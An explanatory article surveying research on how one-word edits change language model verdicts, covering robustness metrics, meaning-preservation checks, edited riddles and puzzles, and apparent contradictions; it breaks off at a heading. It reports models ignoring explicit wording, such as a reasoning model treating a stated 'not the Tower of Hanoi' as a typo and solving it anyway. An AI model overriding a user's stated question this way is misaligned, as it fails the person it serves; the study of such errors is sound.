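# How small wording changes alter the judgements of language models

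## What a small wording change is, and when it should matter

Large language models are programs that continue text, and people use them to answer questions, grade essays, check contracts and compare documents. In each of these jobs, people rely on the model's judgement about a text, such as whether it is true, whether it is consistent, or what score it deserves out of ten. A small change of wording can lead to two opposite errors. The model may change its judgement when the meaning is still the same, or keep its judgement when one new word has reversed the meaning.

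Suppose a model has to judge whether a plant log is consistent. The log reads, "The valve was closed. The valve was open." Most people would say it isn't consistent. Adding "later" to the second sentence ("Later the valve was open") removes the conflict, because a valve can be closed at one time and open at another. Replacing "closed" with "shut" leaves the log exactly as inconsistent as before. The two edits are the same size, one word each, but only the first should change the model's answer.

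The first version of the example is contradictory only if both sentences concern the same moment, and none of its words specify the moment. Dowty (1986), in *The Effects of Aspectual Class on the Temporal Structure of Discourse*, described how readers infer the timing in stories. A sentence that reports an event ("The president walked over to him") usually moves the story forward in time, while a sentence that reports a state ("The president sat behind a huge desk") usually does not. "Was closed" and "was open" report states, so readers assume that they overlap in time and therefore contradict each other. For Dowty, readers infer this overlap and the sentences don't assert it, which is why an adverb can cancel it. Dowty's example is "suddenly", and "later" cancels the overlap more explicitly.

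Even without an adverb, readers sometimes assume that two states don't overlap in time, when the second could not have held during what came just before. So a charitable reader could take even the bare log to mean that somebody opened the valve between two entries. To make "inconsistent" the only right answer, the writer has to put something like "at 09:00" in both sentences.

### What counts as a contradiction

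Strictly, statements contradict each other when no possible situation makes all of them true. *Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) gives this definition first but then adopts a looser one, on which two sentences contradict each other if they are extremely unlikely to be true together. On the looser definition, "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" are a contradiction, even though each could have sold the other a boat. The looser definition suited the paper's purpose of finding discrepancies between reports of the same event. The strict definition is better for a test of reasoning, because the looser one treats some unlikely combinations of statements as if they were impossible.

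An apparent contradiction is a set of statements that seem unable to be true together on first reading, but can be on another reading or in a situation the reader had not thought of. The two boat sales are an example, and so is the valve log, unless something shows that both of its sentences describe the same moment.

Under Aristotle's law of non-contradiction, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006), something cannot both hold and not hold at once "of the same thing and in the same respect". Two statements that seem to conflict may therefore be compatible if they concern different times, things or respects. The same entry separates contradictories, of which exactly one is true, from contraries, which cannot both be true but can both be false. For example, a dog cannot be both black and white, but it may be neither. Both kinds are contradictions on the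 strict definition. "That's not a car, it's a Volkswagen" is neither kind, because the speaker is objecting to the word "car", not denying that a Volkswagen is one.

The labels in standard datasets depend on how much context the reader supplies. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), which introduced the widely used SNLI dataset, points out that annotators can reasonably label the same pair a contradiction or neutral, depending on whether they take both sentences to describe one event. SNLI therefore ties both sentences of every pair to one specific scenario. *PropSegmEnt* (2022) calls the assumption of a shared scenario reference determinacy. In its example from SNLI, a "lonely road" contradicts "a crowd of people" only if both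 sentences describe the same road at the same time.

Annotators disagree when guidelines don't say whether to assume that two sentences describe the same scene. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) discusses a pair of sentences about a Mughal prime minister. The sentences conflict if one man held the post, but not if Nur Jahan's father and husband served different terms. A classifier trained on SNLI has therefore learned a convention about when two sentences describe the same scene, along with whatever it has learned about logic.

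### Right answers, verdicts and four outcomes

The surface form of a text is its words, spelling and word order. Its logical content is the set of conditions under which it is true. A meaning-preserving edit, such as replacing "closed" with "shut", changes only the surface form, while a meaning-changing edit, such as adding "later", also changes the logical content.

A model's input does not mark which wording changes should matter. Software first cuts the text into tokens (words, pieces of words, spaces, punctuation marks) and replaces each with a number. From the sequence of numbers, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A tester gets a judgement either by comparing the probabilities of the candidate answers, such as "yes" and "no", or by letting the program pick one token after another and reading the answer in the resulting text. Tran (2026), in *perturber*,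 a software catalogue of 68 small edits for robustness tests, explains that harmless edits can matter because a doubled space or a look-alike letter from another alphabet gives the model a different sequence of tokens, even though a person reads the text as unchanged.

Here x is the original prompt, x′ is the edited one, C(x) is the right answer, and f(x) is the model's verdict. An edit has four possible outcomes.

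| | Verdict stays: f(x) = f(x′) | Verdict changes: f(x) ≠ f(x′) |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer stays: C(x) = C(x′)** ("closed" becomes "shut") | Rightly steady | Oversensitive |
| **Right answer changes: C(x) ≠ C(x′)** (the second sentence gains "later") | Undersensitive | Rightly changed |

"Rightly" describes whether the verdict should change when the wording does, not whether the verdict is correct. A model that wrongly calls the log consistent with both "closed" and "shut" is still right not to change its verdict between the two. A model that answers "consistent" for every log is never oversensitive, so it would get a perfect robustness score on a test made up only of harmless rewordings.

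On a yes-or-no question, if the right answer stays the same but the verdict changes, exactly one of the two verdicts is wrong. The same is true if the right answer changes but the verdict stays the same. So on a matched pair (two texts that differ only in the edit under test), both kinds of failure mean the model got exactly one text right, while the two "rightly" cells mean it got both right or both wrong. Average accuracy cannot separate these cases. A model that gets both texts right in half of its pairs and both wrong in the other half scores 50%, and so does a model that gets exactly one text right in every pair.

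Researchers therefore usually count flips, which are changes of verdict between the two versions, and report the flip rate, the share of items that flip. Tran gives an example from a study of multiple-choice questions. Swapping easily confused words, such as "their" and "there", changed around fifty answers per model, but net accuracy stayed almost the same on every model because new errors and accidental corrections cancelled out.

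### Degrees of sameness

So far we have assumed that C(x) = C(x′) whenever an edit is called "meaning-preserving", but that label can mean several things. Two texts can have the same truth conditions, the same implications for a listener, or the same right answer to the question somebody is asking, and none of these guarantees the others.

Two sentences have the same truth conditions when every possible situation makes both true or both false. Replacing a word with a synonym is supposed to preserve truth conditions, but often does not. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study of simplified legal French, gives the example of "automobile" and "vehicle", which ordinary speakers use interchangeably but lawyers cannot. Automobiles are only one kind of vehicle, so a policy that covers "vehicles" covers more. Even swapping two names for the same person may change a sentence's truth conditions. "Lois Lane believes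 Superman can fly" seems true, while "Lois Lane believes Clark Kent can fly" seems false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* explains, philosophers dispute whether these sentences differ in their truth conditions or only in what a listener takes from them.

A sentence's implicature is what a listener takes from it beyond its truth conditions. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry states that "p but q" has the same truth conditions as "p and q" but a markedly different meaning. For example, "the valve is old and reliable" and "the valve is old but reliable" are true of the same valves, but only the second suggests that old valves tend to be unreliable. A model asked to describe the writer's attitude should therefore answer differently for the two sentences.

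"Some athletes smoke" normally conveys that not all do, but a speaker can add "indeed, all do" without contradiction. An editor who expands "some" to "some but not all" therefore changes the sentence's truth conditions, even though most listeners already understood it that way. This edit can change the correct answer to a consistency check. "Some of the valves were open. In fact all of them were" is consistent, but "Some but not all of the valves were open. In fact all of them were" is a contradiction.

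The same encyclopedia gives a related example: "The boy did not eat some of the cookies, he ate all the cookies." This is contradictory if "some" means "any", and consistent if the speaker is rejecting "some" as too weak a word. Replacing the single word "some" with "any" leaves only the contradictory reading.

The strength of the "not all" inference also varies from word to word. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that "some" reliably suggests "not all" to people, whereas "warm" suggests "not hot" more weakly. Models may not share these habits. According to the subtitle of *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), thinking makes reasoning models (models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer) read "some" and "or" literally. If that is right, a human rater and a reasoning model could disagree about a sentence containing "some" and both have defensible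 readings.

Whether two wordings have the same right answer depends on the question as much as on the text. If "valve" is changed to "hatch" in both sentences of the log, the log describes a different piece of equipment but is still inconsistent. One edit in Tran's catalogue puts a line such as "I'm really eager to know" before a question about the capital of France, which changes the message, but the answer is still Paris. But "closed" and "shut" are not interchangeable when the question is which word the operator wrote. For counting flips, the degree of sameness that matters is having the same right answer, and a researcher can claim this only for a stated question.

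### How researchers check that two texts mean the same

A study that reports a flip rate on harmless rewordings should include evidence that the rewordings were harmless. Human raters can provide this evidence, but what it shows depends on what researchers ask them. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), three annotators rated whether pairs of prompts for automatic grading required the same evaluation task, regardless of how alike the prompts looked. Their agreement was substantial (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.78).

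In *Hallucination-R1* (2026), at least three graduate students judged whether each of 500 paraphrased questions kept the original's intent and factual reference. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. The human score was 83% for a single paraphrase and 96% for a majority among five, which suggests that testing with only one rewording per question is risky.

Checking by hand is slow, so many studies add a program that tests entailment in both directions. If two sentences entail each other, no situation can make one true and the other false, so they have the same truth conditions. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) kept a rewording only if an NLI classifier scored it above 0.75 in each direction. The logic is sound for statements, although even a perfect entailment test would still allow "and" to be replaced with "but". It suits questions less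 well, because a question is neither true nor false. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* calls it theoretically ill-defined to ask whether a question is true given a premise, and found that annotators fell back on surface features when they had to label such pairs. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, which filtered questions, also required GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini to agree that both versions ask the same thing, carry the same assumptions and allow the same answer.

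Using a second model as a judge is now probably the most common way to check that an edit preserves meaning, and pass rates are high. For *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark of prompt sensitivity, a model judge found five failures of meaning preservation in 2,400 edited items and agreed with human annotators 94% of the time. That agreement is limited evidence that the judge can detect changes in meaning, because a judge that passes nearly everything will agree with humans on nearly everything they pass. If it was equally lenient on the items humans checked, most of the remaining 6% were edits that it passed and humans rejected.

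Longer texts give a paraphrase more chances to change the meaning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), GPT-5.1 compared paraphrased chains of reasoning with the originals, 100 per field, and accepted 98% in science, 93% in mathematics and 92% in logic. Since 8% of the logic paraphrases were rejected, up to eight percentage points of any flip rate on that material could be verdicts that changed for good reason.

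Judges also accept some edits they should reject. Tran had Llama-3.3-70B compare 313 pairs of original and edited text. It labelled only 15% of the edits that deliberately altered the content as "same meaning", against 67% of those meant to be natural and harmless, so it does distinguish between the two kinds. But one of the pairs it accepted changes "What is the capital of France" to a question beginning "Why did the capital of France". The display cuts off the rest, but it is hard to think of an ending that would give both questions the same meaning. The check used only six source texts, a limitation Tran acknowledges.

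*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) combined human and automatic checks of its rewordings. Five annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs from four question sets, alongside model judges and an entailment filter. A stricter run kept only the rewordings that every model judge accepted, and the models' answers were still inconsistent. The combined checks give stronger evidence than any single one would, although the automatic checks may miss the same errors.

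### LexFlip

The easiest way to check whether two prompts mean the same is a similarity score. A sentence embedding turns each text into a list of numbers, and the closer two lists are, the more alike the texts are supposed to be. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports an average similarity of 0.93 between its prompts, above a common threshold of 0.80, as part of its evidence that they mean the same. A test in *LEXFLIP* (Baral, 2026) shows that such a score is weak evidence.

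The usual way to validate a measure of meaning preservation is to give it a sentence paired with itself, which should score highest, and a sentence paired with an unrelated one, which should score lowest. Any measure that merely counts shared words passes. LexFlip pulls shared words and meaning apart. It takes sentences from two Quebec statutes, the Automobile Insurance Act and the Highway Safety Code, and makes one small edit in each that changes its legal force: "doit" (must) becomes "peut" (may), "avant" (before) becomes "après" (after), the insured becomes the insurer, an amount grows tenfold. There are 373 such pairs, and on average the two versions overlap in 93% of their tokens. For a measure m, a sentence s, its edited version s′ and an unrelated sentence u, Baral computes

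margin = [m(s, s) − m(s, s′)] / [m(s, s) − m(s, u)]

This is how far the edit moves the score, as a fraction of the measure's working range. It is 0 if the reversed sentence scores the same as a perfect copy and 1 if it scores the same as an unrelated sentence.

| Measure | Identical | Legal force changed | Unrelated | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment in both directions | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 |
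| Model as judge (deepseek-chat) | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 |
| Share of tokens in common | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| LaBSE (sentence embedding) | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.039 |
| BERTScore (word-by-word embedding match) | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 |

All seven embedding-based measures score between 0.022 and 0.039, lower than a plain count of shared tokens. Embedding-based search engines have the same weakness. In the legal test of *Small Learned Projections for Semantic-Reversal-Aware Retrieval with Spectral Acceleration* (2026), a decoy that differed by one decisive token reached the top ten results in about 81% of 194 cases before the researchers added a correction trained for this problem.

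Entailment does much better, and the logic of "must" and "may" suggests why both directions are needed. On the traditional reading, "must" entails "may". When an edit changes "must" to "may", the original clause therefore entails the edited one, but not the reverse. When an edit changes "may" to "must", only the edited clause entails the original. Baral's results fit this explanation, with margins of 0.424 and 0.473 for the two directions alone and 0.670 when the lower of the two scores is used. The conventional check would still have rejected this measure, because the classifier gives a sentence paired with itself an average score of only 0.78.

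The results for the model judge are awkward because so many studies depend on such judges. It gave identical pairs 10 out of 10, unrelated pairs about 1, and clauses with altered legal force 6.69. It penalised turning a duty into a permission (4.72) more heavily than turning a permission into a duty (8.02), which Baral reads as a sign that the judge scores how serious a change is, not whether there is one. Much of the leniency came from the instructions, which had the judge deduct one point per error. The judge used to detect effects of wording was itself strongly affected by wording, since a barer prompt raised the margin from 0.421 to 0.687, while running the same prompt again moved it by 0.002.

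Human ratings also fail to settle whether a rewording preserves meaning. Baral reanalysed the corpus behind *JUDGEBERT*, in which five law students rated 297 simplified insurance clauses from 1 to 10 for how well they preserved legal meaning. Three of the students gave an average rating of 7.61 and the other two 4.34, and the ratings spanned at least six points on 63% of the clauses. The difference in length between original and simplification predicted the average rating better (r = 0.641) than any embedding or entailment measure (0.482 at best), apparently because the most common error was omission.

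Baral acknowledges several limits. No lawyers rated the LexFlip edits. Baral stipulates that they change the law, which is easy to accept for "must" and "may". The edits come from templates, so a developer could tune a measure to them. The judge results come from one model, using a scoring guide that Baral reconstructed from a published description. The most serious caveat for the main result is that negations, quantifiers and opposites resemble the training data of NLI classifiers, so the entailment score's good margin may reflect familiarity with edits of that form. LexFlip also lacks a control with harmless paraphrases, so it doesn't show how far the entailment score would have dropped if the one new word had not changed the meaning.

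## Riddles whose contradiction disappears when a word is changed

A cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. How is that possible? Three days after Friday is Monday, so the story seems to contradict itself. The contradiction disappears if Friday is the name of the cowboy's horse, because then nothing in the story fixes the day he left. Many popular riddles likewise seem contradictory under the usual reading of some word, and the solver has to find an unusual reading that makes the text true.

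Changing the last "Friday" to "Monday" removes the contradiction. The right answer is now simply that three days after Friday is Monday. The man could still be leaving on a horse called Friday, but there is no longer a reason to suggest it.

Other edits rule out the familiar answer. In the surgeon riddle, which *Decoding Stumpers* (2023) tested on GPT-3 models, a father dies in a traffic accident, and the surgeon who meets his injured son in the operating room recognises the boy as "my son". The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), language models keep giving that answer when the riddle states that the mother died instead of the father, or stresses that the surgeon is a man. This is a clear case of undersensitivity, since the answer stays the same even though the edit makes it impossible. Undersensitivity also occurs in moral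 scenarios and code, but it is easier to study in riddles because researchers know in advance which wrong answer to look for.

### The Riddle Riddle study

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 riddles from the internet and edited each one to remove the trick while keeping its structure and approximate length. They call the edited version a "riddle riddle", a question that looks like a riddle but has a plain answer. In several pairs, the edit changes a single word. "What do you call a fly without wings?" (a walk) becomes "What do you call a fly with wings?" (a fly). Other edits are larger. The cowboy riddle is also included, with Friday and three days changed to Sunday and one night. Another riddle describes something that has cities but no houses and forests but no trees (a map). Its edited version describes something that has all of these (Earth).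 The study therefore covers small edits in general, including one-word edits.

Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each, for 5,400 responses. The prompt labelled each question a "word problem", and the models had to give one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the responses against an answer key and coded each as inventive (it used a trick or a non-literal reading) or literal. A human coder who graded 240 of the responses agreed closely with it (κ of at least 0.90 for accuracy and 0.81 for the type of reasoning). One hundred adults from Princeton University's participant pool each answered six questions on paper, three original and three edited.

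The researchers had planned to accept one answer per question, but while coding the data they found that some questions had other valid answers, so they used a more permissive answer key for the main results. With that key, the models answered 84.9% of the original riddles and 50.7% of the edited ones correctly. People did better on the edited riddles, with 80.5% correct compared with 50.5% on the originals. The stricter key lowers the human scores to 36.7% on the originals and 77.4% on the edited riddles, but the models still do better on the originals and people on the edited versions.

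| | Original riddles (% right) | Edited riddles (% right) | Originals completed almost word for word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
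| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | not tested |

The last column comes from a memorisation test. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word.

Inventive reasoning accounted for 90.8% of the models' errors on the edited riddles. People's errors on the original riddles were more mixed, with 57.6% coming from literal reasoning. Models typically adjusted to the edits, but not enough. Their use of inventive reasoning fell from 82.7% of the original riddles to 49.7% of the edited ones, while people's fell from 63.3% to 11.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception, using inventive reasoning on only about 3% of the edited riddles.

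I'd be careful with the human comparison because the design gave the two groups different starting conditions.

The researchers dropped eight human trials because the participant already knew the riddle. Someone who has never heard the cowboy riddle has no familiar answer to repeat, whereas most of the originals were probably in the models' training data. People who know the originals by heart would make a fairer comparison. Each participant also saw original and edited riddles in one sitting and could learn that some questions had no trick, whereas the models answered every question in a separate call.

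Some of the answer keys are also debatable. The permissive key accepts the horse's name as an answer to the edited cowboy question, so the familiar answer doesn't count as an error there. Another original riddle asks for a number that stays the same when it is added to itself and the sum is multiplied by 4, which has to be 0. The edited version divides by 2 instead, which works for any number. Zero is still a correct answer, but the key lists only "any number". In five pairs, the key codes even the original's answer as literal (a kitten looks and acts like a cat but is not one). These items probably make the result a little less precise, but they're too few to account for a drop of 34 points.

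Fascendini and colleagues report that no response used a thinking mode, the setting that turns on written-out reasoning, so their study doesn't measure the effect of such reasoning. They explicitly switched this mode off only for Qwen3.5, whose long responses kept timing out, and left the other eight models at default settings. If any provider's default included hidden reasoning, some of the differences between models would be due to their settings.

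### Famous puzzles made trivial

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made a minimal edit to each of 97 well-known logic and mathematics puzzles so that the answer became obvious. They call the edited versions "unpuzzles". Four people graded the answers of ten models from 2024 and early 2025, and all ten models did worse on the unpuzzles than on the originals. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 79.4% correct to 17.5%, GPT-4o from 75.3% to 19.6%, and the reasoning model o1 from 86.7% to 59.8%. o3 fell the least, from 87.6% to 74.2%.

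In one of the puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. For all the chameleons to be one colour, the other two counts must both be zero, which makes their difference zero. Two of the starting counts would therefore have to differ by a multiple of 3. The differences are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no.

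The unpuzzle changes 13 to 15. Now there are as many purple chameleons as yellow ones, and if each purple one meets a yellow one, all 47 are maroon after 15 meetings. No theory is needed. Here is what o1 did with it:

1. It called the counts P, Y and M and defined S as the remainder when P + 2Y is divided by 3. No meeting changes S, which is true, and is a version of the argument that solves the original.
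2. It computed the starting value. 15 + 30 = 45, so S = 0.
3. It computed S for the possible endings and got 2 for all purple, 1 for all yellow and 0 for all maroon.
4. It concluded that the chameleons can all turn maroon, because only that ending matches the starting value.

o1's answer is right, but its proof has a gap. A quantity that never changes can show that an ending is impossible, but a matching value doesn't show that the ending can be reached. o1 left out the pairing of purple with yellow, which fills the gap and is the whole solution to the easy version.

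On another unpuzzle, o1 answered wrongly because it applied the original puzzle's solution. The original describes Linda, a former student activist, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The answer is the bank teller, since adding a condition can't make a description more probable. The edited version states that Linda is active in the feminist movement and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in that movement, so the second option is correct. But o1 named the original problem, repeated its options, explained the rule about added conditions and chose the bank teller.

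Malek and colleagues found material from the original puzzle intruding in this way in 38 of o1's 97 solutions. In 22 of those, o1 gave a wrong answer because it reproduced the original solution almost exactly. Six of the 38 had correct final answers, like the one about the chameleons. GPT-4o had 76 such intrusions, 13 of them in solutions with correct final answers. Counting only wrong answers therefore understates how often the original puzzle influences the response.

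Unpuzzle writers were instructed to check that large models still gave the original solution or answer, and to try again if they didn't. This selection makes the gap between puzzle and unpuzzle larger than it would be for random edits, so the percentages don't estimate how often such an edit would cause an error.

### Does written-out reasoning help?

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, found cases in which step-by-step reasoning led models away from the right answer when a familiar question had been changed. Their PuzzleTrivial set has 80 questions based on ten classic puzzles, with a premise changed or a constraint removed so that the solution is simple.

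One example is Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle. In the classic version, a newborn pair of rabbits takes a month to mature and then produces another pair every month, so each month's total is the sum of the previous two (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 pairs). The edited version starts with a pair that is "permanently infertile", so there is never more than one pair. In the paper's example, a model that doesn't write out its reasoning gets this right. The reasoning model dismisses the literal reading as "trivial" in its steps and replaces "permanently" with "temporarily". This restores the classic puzzle, where young rabbits are infertile only until they mature, and the model arrives at the Fibonacci numbers.

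Jang and colleagues sampled 16 responses per question. The cleanest comparisons use the same model with its thinking mode off and on:

| Model | Thinking off (% right) | Thinking on (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5 | 38.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 52.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 | 65.6 |

These are plain accuracy figures. The paper's preferred score counts only responses whose opening paragraphs GPT-4o-mini judges to resemble the reference solution. This filter is meant to exclude cases where the model misunderstood the question, but it removes more responses from some models than from others and can reverse a ranking. The reasoning model QwQ-32B scores higher than Qwen2.5-32B on plain accuracy (38.4% against 30.2%) but slightly lower on the filtered score. Because there are only ten underlying puzzles, a model's behaviour on one or two of them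 could also change its total considerably.

Malek and colleagues tested one closely related pair of models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version. On a subset of 64 unpuzzles, the ordinary version scored 53% and the Thinking version 36%, which agrees with PuzzleTrivial. Two other results seem to conflict with this. Reasoning models got the best scores on unpuzzles in Malek and colleagues' tests, and in *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025), o3 scored 59.7% and GPT-4o 29.5% on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. But o3 and GPT-4o are different models, and o3 may be better for reasons unrelated to its written-out steps.

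For models from early 2025, turning on the thinking mode often made this error more common, even though the strongest reasoning models made it less often than most of their contemporaries. The result for Gemini 2.5 Flash suggests that thinking doesn't always have this effect. None of these studies includes a model released since mid-2026, and the Riddle Riddle study did not compare its early-2026 models with thinking on and off.

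### Three explanations

A model might answer "the horse is called Sunday" to the edited cowboy question for several reasons. It may be reproducing the answer to a riddle that appeared many times in its training data (recall). Training may have taught it that questions phrased like riddles need a non-literal answer, whether or not it has memorised this one (trick expectation). Or it may treat "Monday" as the user's mistake and answer the question the user presumably meant to ask (charitable repair). Repair would be sensible in many conversations, since few people sincerely ask how a cowboy could arrive on Sunday, stay a night and leave on Monday.

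Recall is the explanation with the most direct evidence. The memorisation test measured how much of each riddle a model could reproduce. For each standard deviation of recall, the odds of a correct answer were 43% higher on the original riddles and 24% lower on the edited ones. This is a correlation, and the riddles that models reproduce best may also be the ones that look most like riddles.

Malek and colleagues tested recall more directly by disguising the puzzles. They changed the setting and vocabulary of 64 unpuzzles but kept the logic. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch teams. If a model fails because it recognises the text, it should do better on the disguised version. All nine models did, with gains ranging from 5 percentage points for o3 (75% to 80%, or about three questions) to 19 for GPT-4o (33% to 52%). However, the researchers used o1 and a Gemini model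 to write the disguised versions and kept only those that the model that wrote them also solved, which probably inflates the gains.

Recall of the text can't be the whole explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 43% of the riddles almost word for word, but Claude scored 34.6% on the edited versions and Gemini scored 86.0%. So a model can have memorized a riddle and still answer the edited version correctly. Qwen3.5 completed only one riddle almost word for word and still missed about half of the edited ones. However, it closely paraphrased many of the originals, and a model can learn a riddle's answer without learning its exact wording.

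The evidence that riddle-like questions make models expect a trick is weaker than the Riddle Riddle paper suggests. Fascendini and colleagues conclude that riddle-like form triggers inventive reasoning, and they connect this with how often task patterns appear in training text. But every edited question in their set has a famous original, so riddle-like form and familiar wording always occur together. The coding doesn't separate them either, because "inventive" covers both the old riddle's answer and a newly invented trick, and only the old answer is a sign of recall. Since the data are public, somebody could recode the wrong answers for this distinction without running new tests.

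In one *PHANTOM RECALL* variant, a dog crosses a river without getting any fur wet. The stock answer is that the river is frozen, but the variant is set on a hot, rainy day, so the intended answer is presumably that the dog is bald. A model that recalled the stock answer would get such an item wrong, but one that merely expected some trick could still get it right. However, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report accuracy for all 149 variants together, so their totals don't show which of these happened.

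Signs of charitable repair appear in models' written-out reasoning. Jang and colleagues found that reasoning models often suppose that the question contains a typo, a mistranslation or another input error. In one case, a model was told explicitly that a problem was not the Tower of Hanoi (a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs), but it treated this statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. The rabbit example looks similar, since the word "infertile" appears in the reasoning before the model changes its meaning. These signs are evidence that the model noticed the edit. They don't prove that repair caused the error, because a model already heading for the familiar solution might mention a typo as a justification.

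If the errors come from the model repairing the wording, telling it that the wording is deliberate should remove most of them. Jang and colleagues tried something close to this with Qwen3-32B, adding hints that the problem had no typographical errors and that the model must follow the instructions as written. They tested the hints only on the mathematical part of their dataset, which consists of competition problems with an added condition. With thinking on, the hints raised accuracy from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7% on one set of problems, and from 30.6% to between 32.0% and 40.5% on the other. Even the best of these results were below the 43.4% and 47.1% that the same model scored with thinking off and no hint.

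Even this result is shaky, because three of the six mathematical examples printed in the paper have faulty answer keys. One asks for the solutions of (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2 and gives "x = 3 or x = −1", although x = −1 makes the denominator zero. A model that checks for division by zero is marked wrong, which could make careful reasoning look like stubbornness. Another gives 1/36 as the smallest positive value of an expression that can equal 1/84. The third asks for the least value of a + b, which doesn't exist because b can be any number above 1.

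Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also tried prompts that forbid assumptions, this time on puzzles. Accuracy rose for all five open models, by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points. But their strategy combined two instructions, and either could have produced the gain. "Do not use any external knowledge" is aimed at recall, while the instruction not to make assumptions about missing information is aimed more at repair.

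Separating the explanations would take two changes made independently on the same set of questions. One is to tell the model that the wording is exactly as intended. The other is to replace the famous riddle with a newly written question in the same style, which also has a plain answer but no well-known original. The explanations then predict different results:

| Question | Recall | Trick expectation | Charitable repair |
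|---|---|---|---|
| Edited famous riddle | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Edited famous riddle, with a note that the wording is deliberate | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| New riddle-like question with a plain answer | Right | Wrong | Right |

The note would need a control, such as an equally long instruction to read carefully, because any extra instruction might increase the edited word's effect on the answer. The new questions would also need plainly worded versions, to show that the model can solve them when they don't look like riddles.

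None of the four studies ran this combination. The disguised unpuzzles are closest to the new questions, but they keep the logic and puzzle format of a familiar problem, so a model might still recognise the type. GPT-4o improved by 19 points when the wording changed, which recall explains well, but it still got 48% of the disguised questions wrong. Some of those errors may come from trick expectation and some from ordinary reasoning mistakes.

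## Statements and instructions that only seem to conflict

In the valve log, the word "later" removed the contradiction by making the second sentence about a different time. Other words remove a conflict by adding a quantity, adding a second object, or attributing the disputed view to someone. The table has one pair of each kind. In the notation, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ∀x means "for every x" (here, every pump).

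| The new word supplies | Before | After | Before, in notation | After, in notation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A time | The valve was closed. The valve was open. | The valve was closed. Later the valve was open. | ¬O(t) ∧ O(t) | ¬O(t₁) ∧ O(t₂), with t₁ before t₂ |
| A quantity | All the pumps work. Pump 3 doesn't. | Most of the pumps work. Pump 3 doesn't. | ∀x W(x) ∧ ¬W(3) | Most x: W(x), ∧ ¬W(3) |
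| A different object | The gate is locked. The gate is unlocked. | The gate is locked. The other gate is unlocked. | L(a) ∧ ¬L(a) | L(a) ∧ ¬L(b) |
| A speaker or believer | The tank is empty. The tank isn't empty. | The tank is empty. Reportedly the tank isn't empty. | E ∧ ¬E | E ∧ S(¬E), where S means "somebody says that" |

The new word doesn't always remove the conflict. "Most of the pumps work" is compatible with one broken pump only if there are at least three pumps, because one out of two isn't most.

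"Later", "most" and "other" change the claim about the equipment. With "reportedly", the writer attributes the claim to somebody else and no longer vouches for it. A reader can then accept both sentences and conclude that the report about the tank is wrong.

### A missing word: mammoths in December

Leaving out a word of this kind can let a model take a reading that the user didn't intend. In informal tests in 2025, GPT-4 answered "yes" when a user asked whether mammoths were still alive in December. (The app sometimes used GPT-5 instead, and the tester didn't check every time which model had answered.)

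Most people hear "in December" as "last December", so they take the question of whether mammoths were alive in December to be about the most recent one, and the answer is no. But the question can also mean whether there was any December when mammoths were alive. The answer is then yes, and mammoths were still living on Wrangel Island, off Siberia, when the Egyptians built the Great Pyramids. Adding "last" leaves only the first reading.

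The missing word can't be the whole cause, because GPT-4 answered "no" when the question was about mainland mammoths, which were also alive in some Decembers. A model that consistently took the "some December" reading would have answered "yes" both times. The tester suggests that "mammoths were still alive" became a common idea in the training text because many news articles reported mammoths surviving on Wrangel Island longer than scientists had believed. If so, the ambiguous wording allowed a "yes", and familiar text made GPT-4 likely to give it, much as with the edited riddles. This is a guess based on a handful of questions. GPT-5 answered the mammoth question correctly.

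### Moore's paradox

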